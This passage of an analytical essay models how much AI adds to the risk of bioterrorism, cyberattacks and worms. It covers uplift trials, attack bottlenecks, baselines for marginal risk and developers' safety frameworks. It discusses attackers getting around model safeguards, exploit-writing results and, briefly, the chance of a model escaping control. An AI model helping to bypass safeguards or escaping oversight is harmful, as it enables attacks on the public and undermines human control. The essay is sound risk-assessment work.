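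The largest rise, for invoice fraud, has a different problem. The simulated experts justified it by saying that AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims, but neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people). The estimate must therefore come mainly from the language model's prior assumptions about AI and phishing rather than from the score.

The nine models also assume that every attacker can use the AI without safeguards and that defenders don't react. Murray's team calls the results illustrative and advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers, though it thinks the results may help set priorities. Even the ranking of scenarios seems to me a shaky guide for defenders, because only one of the nine models uses human estimates of uplift.

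### Measuring the gain directly

An uplift study replaces some of this judgement with an experiment. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose reporting the result as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

People without AI should still have search engines and other ordinary tools. Vaccaro's team also recommends testing the AI alone, to see whether the people using it contribute anything or just pass on its answers. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the team treats as a warning that the AI has made something newly possible. The nine cyber models also have trouble with attacks that nobody attempts today, because multiplying zero attackers by any number still gives zero.

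The best public evidence on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

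The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those in the AI group who succeeded tended to do so about six days sooner. Assembling DNA went less well, because the models often produced incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model.

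Other studies test planning or computer work, which is cheaper and safer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by Amazon in which non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. One group used a search engine, another used an AI model, and a third wrote a plan without AI and then revised it with AI. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group each came from. The AI-assisted plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the team confirmed a material gain over public tools only in the radiological domain. An AI can give excellent instructions and still add little if people can get most of what they need from a search engine.

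The uplift from AI seems to depend a great deal on the type of task. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier study of 57 novices whose accuracy on computer-based tasks was 4.16 times as high with AI, far above any ratio in the laboratory trial. The evidence on hacking is more limited. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one student with no hacking experience who used AI agents on security exercises, but a single case without a comparison group can't give an uplift ratio.

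### What a null result does to a risk model

The trial had only nine successes in total, so chance could easily hide a real effect. Success rates of 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it therefore don't prove that AI gives novices no help. By a rough calculation, if AI doubled a 6.6% success rate, a trial of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

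Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. It gave a ratio of about 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% chance that AI helps at all. For the core sequence as a whole, the ratio was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The team added this analysis after the trial because few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

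The ratio for the whole sequence is the one to put into Righetti's bioterrorism model, where $L$ is the chance of making a virus in a working laboratory. Using the ratio for a typical task three times in a row would give 1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42, or about 2.9, which is above the upper limit for the sequence. Changing only the success rate of STEM graduates gives these yearly chances of an epidemic:

- Baseline: 0.17%
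- Ratio of 0.69: 0.16%
- Ratio of 1.32: 0.19%
- Ratio of 2.35: 0.23%
- Righetti's hypothetical trial, a ratio of 11: 0.57%

The trial therefore gives good reason to think that mid-2025 models were far from the scenario imagined by Righetti, who is also one of the trial's senior authors. The remaining uncertainty matters little in this model because PhDs account for most of the baseline risk. If novices accounted for nearly all of it, a ratio of 2.35 would more than double the total risk.

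Vaccaro's team recommends equivalence tests for this situation. Researchers decide in advance what size of gain would worry them, then check whether the data rule it out. The team's example is a fivefold gain, which the laboratory trial comfortably rules out, but the trial can't rule out a gain of 50%. Its result is therefore reassuring only if a 50% gain would be too small to change a decision.

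### From the trial to the field

Real attackers differ from trial participants in ways that both raise and lower the estimate of how much AI helps. Students who sign up for a summer study may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive. In Hong's trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Among the rest, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of the internet group, a slightly larger gap than in the full sample. Attackers can also work in teams, pay for help or ask questions on forums, none of which the trial allowed. Such help would probably raise the success rate without AI and leave less for AI to add.

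Time limits also make results hard to interpret. After eight weeks, the AI group was further along than the internet group but had not finished more often. With six more months, the AI group might have completed more viruses, or the internet group might have caught up.

The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, all of which an attacker would have to find, pay for and hide. The trial is still useful for Righetti's model, because $L$ already assumes a working laboratory and other factors cover money and the police. But 5% and 7% are not estimates of the chance that a novice's whole attack succeeds. The trial also used models without their safety filters, so its results apply most directly to attackers who can get around safeguards or who use open-weight models without them.

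The hardest gap to close is between the models in a trial and the models available when someone uses its results. Hong's trial measured models from mid-2025, and people's skill at using AI changes too. Vaccaro's team suggests collecting results from many uplift studies and fitting an equation that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

$$U \approx \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n$$

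Each $BM$ is a score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is the weight that past studies imply for it. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift within a day and reserve human trials for occasional checks or for cases where the prediction crosses a threshold. This would give SaferAI's expert judgements a firmer basis, but the method needs many comparable studies, and few exist. The estimates would also be least reliable for a model that scores higher than any in the earlier studies, which is when developers would most want them.

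Until there are more studies, a modeller can at least check an expert's curve against the few measured points, including one from Hong's trial. Leading models were already beating experts on some biology benchmarks, but the trial's best estimate was that they made novices 1.3 times as likely to complete the core laboratory work. Any curve that turns such scores into a tenfold gain for novices in mid-2025 is wrong.

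## The steps that stay hard

However much AI helps with one step, that help can multiply the success rate of the whole attack only up to a ceiling, because no step can succeed more than 100% of the time:

$$\text{largest possible multiplier} = \frac{1}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the step's current chance of success, given that the earlier steps worked. An AI that makes an 80% step certain to succeed multiplies the success rate of the whole attack by 1.25. If the step is a bottleneck that works only 2% of the time, the AI can multiply that rate by at most 50.

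Suppose an attack has five steps, with success rates of 80%, 80%, 90%, 90% and 2%. All five succeed about 1% of the time. Two AI models could change this in different ways:

- Model A makes the four easy steps certain but doesn't help with the last one. The attack now works 2% of the time, 1.9 times as often as before.
- Model B makes the hard step certain but doesn't help with the others. The attack now works 52% of the time, 50 times as often as before.

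On a benchmark with one test per step, Model A would score 80% and Model B only 20%, although Model B is far more dangerous. A modeller therefore needs to know which tests a model passed, which an average score doesn't show.

The hardest step also depends on the attacker. Given the inputs to Righetti's bioterrorism model, help with laboratory work could multiply the number of successful attacks by science and engineering graduates by up to 100, and help with planning by up to 3. For biology PhDs, the limits are 5 and 1.5. If AI also lowered a third barrier by making it easier to find a virus able to cause an epidemic, Righetti's estimate would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 deaths a year, with a 90% interval from 3,000 to 984,000.

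### A risk model built around one step

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) builds its risk model around a single bottleneck. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attacker doesn't have to break into each one separately. The paper considers worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and divides the work of making one into developing an "elite exploit" and everything else. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives the attacker at least administrator-level control remotely, and works on more than 10 million systems.

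They estimated how likely different attackers are to manage each part within 12 months, and surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The table lists the authors' estimate first, then the median expert's, then the median superforecaster's. The last column assumes the attacker already has the exploit. An estimate of 0% means a remote chance.

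| Attacker | Could develop the exploit | Could do everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% / 0% / 0% | 1% / 0% / 1% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% | 8% / 0% / 7% |
| Ten experienced hackers | 6% / 1% / 25% | 33% / 5% / 50% |
| 100 state-level hackers | 33% / 27% / 70% | 100% / 55% / 95% |
| 1,000 state-level hackers | 95% / 94% / 95% | 100% / 98% / 99% |

The best evidence that the exploit is the hard part comes from 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea and Russia had used elite exploits from the leak in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti's main dataset contains no other major worm attack since 2009. The agency's analysts had reportedly spent almost a year on one of the exploits, and brokers now offer $1 million to $7 million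 for comparable ones. Most of the other software in the two worms was free.

The same episode shows that the rest of the work is not easy. Thousands of lone hackers could download the leaked tools, and some would probably have been willing to release a destructive worm, but none launched one on that scale. Even WannaCry, which state hackers made, was full of errors. Lone hackers also had little time, because Microsoft had already published a patch and most users would install it within a few months.

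### What happens when AI removes the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti asked what would follow if AI reached a threshold they call Elite Exploit Uplift. The threshold is met if a study finds that access to the best AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. They assume that anyone can download the model and that it has no safeguards.

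Their risk model puts the added damage at roughly $1–10 billion a year, with wide intervals. It counts only the first major worm, since that attack might lead to better defences or to copycats, and it leaves out any help AI gives defenders. Survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. The median expert's probability of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%. Expected damage from all such worms rose from $15 billion to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster.

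Both methods imply that the risk would grow severalfold, but the direct answers imply tens of billions of dollars in added damage. Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' estimates of current damage implausible, because past worms suggest about $1 billion a year. The multiples are easier to believe than the dollar amounts, though people who overstate today's risk tenfold may misjudge the multiple too.

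The survey was small, with 21 respondents in the first wave and 17 in the second. Only four of the 17 were experts, and the expert figures in the table come from them. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. All the respondents received a 16-page version of the report without Halstead and Righetti's estimates, so their agreement about the bottleneck may partly reflect what they had read.

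The published inputs also show that when one step gets easier, the next-hardest step limits the risk. For professional hackers working alone, Elite Exploit Uplift raises the chance of developing the exploit from 0.1% to 25%, a 250-fold increase. If their chance of doing everything else stays at 8%, they complete both parts only 2% of the time. Multiplying the published median inputs for all five kinds of attacker, including estimates of their willingness to attack, gives a 4.2% chance of a worm per year in the baseline, nearly all of it from states. Changing only the lone professionals' chance of developing the exploit raises the total to 5.8%, or 1.4 times the baseline.

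A threefold rise therefore requires AI to help with the rest of the work or to help stronger groups. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that can develop such exploits would probably also be good at the other tasks, since both depend on coding ability. Some respondents also expected larger groups to gain.

However, the 1.4 depends on an assumption that may overstate the bottleneck. The model treats all attackers of one kind as equally able, so the 8% is the chance that every lone professional can do the rest of the work. If it were instead the share who can, the survey's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers would leave 200 to 2,000 people able to complete both parts, and at least one of them would probably try. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

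### How quickly the threshold came closer

The median expert expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029 (a later chapter of the report gives 2032 and 2030). They answered before Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model much better at hacking than its predecessors, in April 2026. When Anthropic asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

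Halstead and Righetti say the forecast dates "now appear conservative". They don't think AI has met the threshold, because when they finished the report, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. None of the exploits Anthropic described had all the elite features at once. The results also came from Anthropic's own expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled people working alone. Still, Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a freely downloadable Mythos without safeguards would meet it. Anyone who based a risk estimate on the forecast dates would have concluded that developers had several years to prepare for something that may have been only months away.

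### Measuring difficulty by cost

A step can also be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of time, effort or knowledge, even if it usually works. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) look for the stages of an attack that demand the most from the attacker in these ways, or that are hardest to repeat across many targets. They used records of real breaches and asked security experts to estimate how demanding each stage of past attacks was relative to the others. They argue that AI's main danger in hacking is that it could make the demanding stages quick and easy. They propose tracking a "basket" of typical attacks over time, much as statisticians measure inflation with a basket of goods.

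The stage of an attack that takes the most work may not be the one most likely to fail. A hypothetical attack needs 100 hours of work. One stage takes 60 hours and works 95% of the time, while another takes 5 hours and works 2% of the time. If AI does the long stage in 6 hours, the attack takes 46 hours, and the attacker can make 2.2 times as many attempts in the same time. Raising that stage's success rate to 100% would make the attack only 5% more likely to succeed. If AI makes the unreliable stage always work, each attempt becomes 50 times as likely to succeed, though it takes just as long. In the formula for expected harm, reducing the work mostly raises the number of attempts, $f$, and improving reliability mostly raises the probability of success, $p$.

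The gain from cutting costs also has a ceiling. If a stage accounts for a share $c$ of the total cost, removing it lets the attacker make at most $1/(1-c)$ times as many attempts on the same budget. For the 60-hour stage, that is 2.5 times. But this assumes the same attackers, and a large fall in cost can bring in new ones. Halstead and Righetti think an elite exploit costs roughly $100,000 to $1 million to develop. A criminal group with a $1 million budget might afford that, but a lone professional with $10,000 could not. The survey respondents estimated that lone professionals are about a hundred times as numerous as such groups.

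Rodriguez and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges linked to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, but about 6% on exploiting software flaws. The team concluded that AI of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale. The framework calls for measures of time saved, but a 40% success rate on avoiding detection doesn't show how many hours an attacker would save.

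### Time

Some attackers have the skill and the money but run out of time or patience. Suppose, for illustration, that half as many people finish a project each time its length doubles. If 100 people would finish a one-month project, 50 would finish a two-month project, 25 a four-month project and about 8 a year-long one. Under this rule, an AI that cut a project from 24 months to 3 would produce eight times as many finishers, even if it taught them nothing they couldn't have learned alone.

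The history of worms fits this pattern loosely. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that ILOVEYOU, a worm released in 2000, took one person two weeks to make. They think building the parts of WannaCry and NotPetya took state-level hackers at least a year. The growing effort needed to make a worm may be one reason lone hackers stopped launching major ones, although better defences both raised that effort and blocked many of the old methods.

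Deadlines can matter even for attackers who never give up. An attacker who needed a year to build a worm around the leaked 2017 tools would have finished after most of the vulnerable computers had been patched. Help from AI must therefore work within months, so the three-month limit in Elite Exploit Uplift matters. An uplift study's result is hard to use in a risk model unless the study reports how long successful participants took.

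### Why a low product can mislead

Multiplying average success rates understates the chances of skilled attackers, and it also ignores the fact that attackers can try again. If each try has a 2% chance and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

which is 64% after 50 tries and 87% after 100. An attacker who can try 100 times barely has a bottleneck, and an AI that makes the step certain would raise the chance of success by a factor of only 1.15. Ignoring retries therefore makes the baseline too low and the gain from AI too high.

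A 2% success rate on a step could mean that each try has a 2% chance of working, in which case persistence helps, or that only 2% of people have the necessary skill, in which case the other 98% will still fail on their hundredth try. Most steps probably involve both luck and skill. Failure can also get the attacker caught. If each try has a 2% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% chance of capture, the chance of succeeding before capture is $0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.1)$, or about 17%, even with unlimited tries. A single percentage from an expert or a benchmark doesn't distinguish between these cases, so modellers should ask how many tries it covers and what the attacker risks with each failure.

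Attackers can also avoid a hard step. The states behind the 2017 worms didn't have to develop the exploits they used, and a rich attacker may be able to buy one. Expert reviewers told Halstead and Righetti of three other kinds of worm that might do comparable damage without an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti leave these worms out of their model but say that AI might make them feasible sooner.

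A second route also limits how much an attacker gains from a better main route. If the main route works 2% of the time and an independent one works 5% of the time, an attacker who tries both succeeds 6.9% of the time. Making the main route certain to work then multiplies the chance of success by about 15, rather than by 50. A team that tests only the main route could also miss an AI that makes the other one easy. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to change their methods as AI makes some stages cheaper, so they plan to keep updating their list of bottlenecks.

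## The baseline against which added risk is measured

The extra damage in Halstead and Righetti's worm model is a difference between two imagined years, one with a certain AI capability and one without it. So are the extra deaths in Righetti's bioterrorism model. Anterola and colleagues write the difference for each kind of attack $j$ and add up the results:

$$\Delta E[H] = \sum_j \left(E[H_j]^{\text{AI}} - E[H_j]^{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

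An estimate of added risk depends on the baseline as much as on the AI model, and the estimator chooses the baseline. Suppose a developer is about to publish an open-weight model that would help criminals with one kind of attack, which would then cost victims $400 million a year. The table uses invented numbers to show the yearly harm if criminals had to use something else instead.

| What criminals would use otherwise | Harm per year | Added by the release |
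|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | $100 million | $300 million |
| Internet search, without a chatbot | $120 million | $280 million |
| The developer's previous model | $200 million | $200 million |
| The best closed model on sale, with its safeguards | $340 million | $60 million |
| The best open-weight model | $390 million | $10 million |

The release adds $300 million in harm compared with a world without AI, quadrupling the total, but $10 million, or less than 3%, compared with the best open-weight model. Both figures are correct. The larger one measures all the harm AI has made possible, of which only $10 million would be avoided if this developer cancelled this release.

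The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, but it can mislead. This comparison makes a company that is only catching up with its rivals look alarming, and it can make a market leader that releases many small improvements look harmless. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also lists human performance on the same tasks as a baseline. Human performance helps people interpret a score, but it doesn't provide an estimate of yearly harm to subtract when calculating added risk.

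### The argument for marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate over open-weight models with *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that people worried about these models should measure how much risk the models add beyond that from closed models and ordinary technology such as search engines. If a search engine already finds the same dangerous instructions, withholding the model protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly holds that a danger belongs in a company's safety framework only if the model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

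Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them, but Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison with the baseline can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Most evaluations of open-weight models still don't make this comparison systematically, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

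Other industries make similar comparisons. Under one principle in European transport regulation, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This rule gets stricter if transport gets safer. The best available AI model gets more capable every few months, so a rule that allows a small increase in risk over that model gets looser.

### Small steps that nobody adds up

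Suppose a certain attack costs victims $100 million a year, and every developer follows a rule that a new model may add up to 20% to the harm possible with the best model already available. If twelve releases in a row each add 10%, all of them pass, and the yearly harm reaches $314 million. If the developers had measured from the original $100 million, the second release would have broken the rule, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

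Williams and colleagues and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) both compare this to a frog that doesn't notice the water heating up. It helps a little to state the added risk in absolute terms, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The first and last of the twelve releases each add 10%, but the first adds $10 million and the last adds $28.5 million.

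Risk can also go uncounted when several companies act at once. In a discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant imagines three equally risky developers whose total risk is 89.28%, although the third adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk from the other two. Each developer can truthfully report that it adds 2.88 points to the risk from the others. Their three assessments then total 8.64 points and leave out the remaining 80.64.

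Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in the law. A worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two of them is enough to cause a deadly cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that protecting the worker would have made no difference, because the other mines offered no protection. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

### What developers' policies allow

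Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them compare their models with competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table summarises those six policies. For Meta, it uses the newer version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Developer | Version | Comparison with other models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but must then press the US government to act |
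| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable ones, but must announce this and stay more protective than that developer |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust its security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Version 2 | Leaves out harms that people could already cause without general-purpose AI, and tests similar outside models for comparison |
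| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers the gain over existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers the gain over public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. Google DeepMind uses two baselines. Anterola and colleagues note that the company's cyber threshold compares a model with a world "without generative AI", but its security levels can depend on what competitors have released. OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't specify a baseline.

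Meta's policy has become stricter on this point. Its 2025 version counted a model as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies offered equally capable models, neither would be necessary, so neither would count. Version 2 requires safeguards for any model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, even if other models could too. Only the highest risk level still refers to models that "uniquely enable" a scenario, and a model can also reach that level in another way.

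Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that one company's safeguards do little good when an equally capable model lacks them. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could match a competitor's weaker safeguards without raising the total risk of misuse only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. But a criminal who uses a famous chatbot may never have looked for a less guarded one, and models with different strengths may be more useful together.

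The argument is even weaker for accidents. Harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who use a poorly guarded model, whatever other companies do. Similarly, if one AI model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding an independent model with the same chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2%.

A company also has to know that its competitor's model is as capable as its own and less well guarded. Companies know far less about a competitor's model than about their own, and even their own can be hard to assess. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than the other developer, which would keep it from becoming the least careful company. But if the least careful company lowered its standards, OpenAI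 could lower its own to just above that level.

### Fixed dates, totals and the whole market

One remedy is to compare every model with the technology available on the same date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Developers are inconsistent about which they use, and the paper's first recommendation is that they state their choice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with every available model, because some widely available models already lack sufficient safeguards. It suggests standard tools, such as internet search, as the baseline instead.

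A baseline with a fixed date attributes to a new model the harm that older models already made possible. In the first table, a baseline without AI attributes $300 million in annual harm to a release, though cancelling that release would prevent only $10 million. A developer can avoid misleading readers by publishing the total and both differences: $400 million a year with the model, $300 million more than without AI, and $10 million more than with the best open-weight model.

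Somebody also has to add up the risk across the whole market, and no developer has enough access to competitors' models to do this well. A regulator could limit the total. If the limit in the example of twelve releases were $250 million a year, the tenth release would break it by raising the harm from $236 million to $259 million. The tenth developer would then have to hold back its model, although the model would add no more in percentage terms than each of the nine before it. A fairer rule would require all ten developers to strengthen their safeguards, but the regulator would need power over all of them, including any that had published their weights and could not take them back.

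These difficulties don't justify letting each company use the newest competing model as its only baseline. Comparing a model with those already on the market helps in deciding whether cancelling its release would reduce risk. But whether the model needs safeguards should depend on a fixed baseline, because otherwise every company could justify omitting them by citing the others' models.

### How long the difference lasts

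A new model adds risk over what others offer only until someone else releases an equivalent. If it adds $D$ dollars of harm a year and others match it after $L$ months, the harm it adds is roughly

$$D \times \frac{L}{12}$$

Suppose a closed model would add $200 million of risk a year if its developer removed the safeguards. Removing them would add about $67 million if an equally capable open-weight model appears after 4 months, $117 million if it appears after 7 months, and $200 million if it appears after a year.

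Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to seven months behind in hacking ability.

Halstead and Righetti argue that developers setting capability thresholds for misuse should count harm over a window of about 6–12 months. One reason is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which a 2025 estimate put six months behind. The other is that regulators often use the amount of computing used to train a model to decide which models to cover. According to the estimates they cite, each year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing as the year before. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a $100 million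 training run to between $6 million and $31 million within a year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today might take only 1.7 to 5 × 10²⁵ next year, which could put it below a regulatory threshold.

Epoch AI's newer estimate suggests a window shorter than six months, at least for general capabilities. But a short window brings back the accumulation problem, because the extra harm continues after a competitor catches up, and neither company counts it if each compares itself with the other. A release can also shorten the window, since competitors learn from it, so the developer shouldn't treat its length as independent of the decision to release.

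The formula also spreads harm evenly over the year. If attackers need months to learn to use a new tool, a four-month lead makes little difference. If they do most of their damage in the first weeks, before defenders have repaired their software, a short lead matters a great deal.

Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents about giving vetted defenders, including Microsoft and Google, an unrestricted model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondents thought this would be less risky than immediate open release, but several doubted that four months was enough. If open-weight models are only four months behind, a developer can't give defenders much more time than that.

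The median respondents also thought that keeping models closed and guarded would reduce the risk. But they had to assume for the survey that open-weight models would be no better than the best ones of August 2024. If open-weight models were instead a few months behind closed ones, much of that benefit would disappear once they caught up.

A comparison made on release day can also go out of date even if no competing model appears, because people can retrain an open-weight model and weaken its protections. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends setting conditions in advance that trigger a new comparison.

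### Safeguards on or off

The estimator may also need to measure a model both with its safeguards and without them, because criminals may get around the safeguards. Suppose a closed model adds $20 million a year in harm with safeguards that work and $200 million without them. If there is a 10% chance that criminals will have a reliable way around the safeguards all year, the expected added harm is 0.9 × $20 million + 0.1 × $200 million, or $38 million.

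Companies rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* explains that only tests without safeguards show how much risk would arise if the safeguards failed, and that tests with them are needed to find out whether they work. Meta assigns its risk level to the model without safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains once they are in place. Test results without safeguards matter most for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

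Estimators also can't simply subtract the harm an existing model adds from the harm a new one would add. Suppose a competitor's open-weight model already adds $150 million a year in harm. Releasing the closed model would not reduce harm, because criminals would keep using the open-weight model. But subtracting the $150 million from the closed model's $20 million would incorrectly show a reduction of $130 million.

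### When almost nobody works without AI

Murray and colleagues rely mostly on records of past attacks for their baseline without AI. They note that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect records of attacks made without AI to become scarce as attackers adopt AI in ways outsiders can't see. Public databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI was involved, even when other sources confirm that it was.

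Anterola and colleagues' cyber model already has this problem. Its "no-AI" baseline is an estimate, published in early 2026, that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. Some criminals were using AI by then, so the figure includes some of the harm that the model is supposed to measure separately. If AI caused a tenth of it, the true baseline would be $450 billion, and subtracting $500 billion would understate the added harm by $50 billion a year.

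Using older records doesn't fully solve this. An estimate from 2022 includes little harm from AI, but the number of targets, their defences and the value of what they hold have all changed since then. An estimator wants a baseline for the present year without AI, which nobody can observe.

Jackson and colleagues think that uplift studies may become the only way to estimate the gain from AI. But the results of the group without AI are also becoming harder to interpret. People who learned to program or do research with AI may perform worse without it than people did in 2022, which would exaggerate the gain. Many search engines now answer questions with AI-written text, so a group that has only the internet may get help from AI anyway, which would make the gain look smaller. Researchers could repeat the same tasks over several years and compare each new group with earlier groups that worked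 without AI, but they would have to allow for other changes over that time, such as in education and in what is available online.

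## How often attacks are attempted

A baseline needs an estimate of how often people would attack without the AI. This rate is part of $f$, the number of attempts per year in the formula for expected harm. Ransomware modellers can count past attempts. For engineered epidemics there is almost nothing to count, since no terrorist has ever caused one. Modellers have to work from records of lesser plots, the number of years without an attack, or the frequency of other kinds of violence.

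### What the databases count

START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, runs the largest public databases of ideologically motivated attempts to get or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In its Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database, Righetti counted 581 attempts to obtain such a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. A newer count in START's *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* lists 593 events from 1990 to 2024, or about 17 a year.

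Few of these events resemble an attempt to start an epidemic. Of the 581 events, 130 involved biological agents, and individuals acting alone account for 48 of those. In most of the 48, the person wanted toxins such as ricin, poisons that can't spread from person to person. That leaves 13 cases in about 30 years, or about 0.4 a year.

Older records give very different totals. Righetti also cites the weapons researcher Seth Carus, who found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists interested in biological weapons, in eight of which they acquired them. That is one case every seven years, while the 130 biological events in START's database come to nearly four a year. Some of the difference may be a real increase, but definitions probably explain much of it. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, includes plots and "proto-plots"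 as well as attacks. *Breaking taboos*, a journal article on why insurgents pursue these weapons, reports that only 224 of its 517 cases involved use of a weapon. Counting every entry as an attack would more than double the rate.

The databases also miss cases. START keeps criminal cases in a separate database, according to its *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025), so a poisoner with a private grudge may not appear in the main one. Nobody records plans abandoned in secret, and US police forces don't have to report ideological plots that they stop. Righetti gives the example of ricin, for which the public record has about eight US incidents this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists felt strongly that more than 10 people a year actually intend to use it.

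Unrecorded failures don't necessarily mean that the present risk is higher than it looks. Among the 48 recorded biological cases involving individuals, 10 people obtained the agent, a success rate of 21%. If there were 30 times as many attempts and all the unrecorded ones failed, the success rate would be 0.7%, but there would still be 10 successes. The undercount matters more for estimating how much AI could increase the number of successes. If AI made every attempt succeed, successes would rise less than fivefold on the recorded figures, but 144-fold counting the 1,392 hypothetical unrecorded attempts.

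### A rate from zero events

The absence of an event is still evidence about its rate. If the event has the same chance $p$ of happening each year, the chance of $n$ years without it is $(1-p)^n$. The rule of three gives the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

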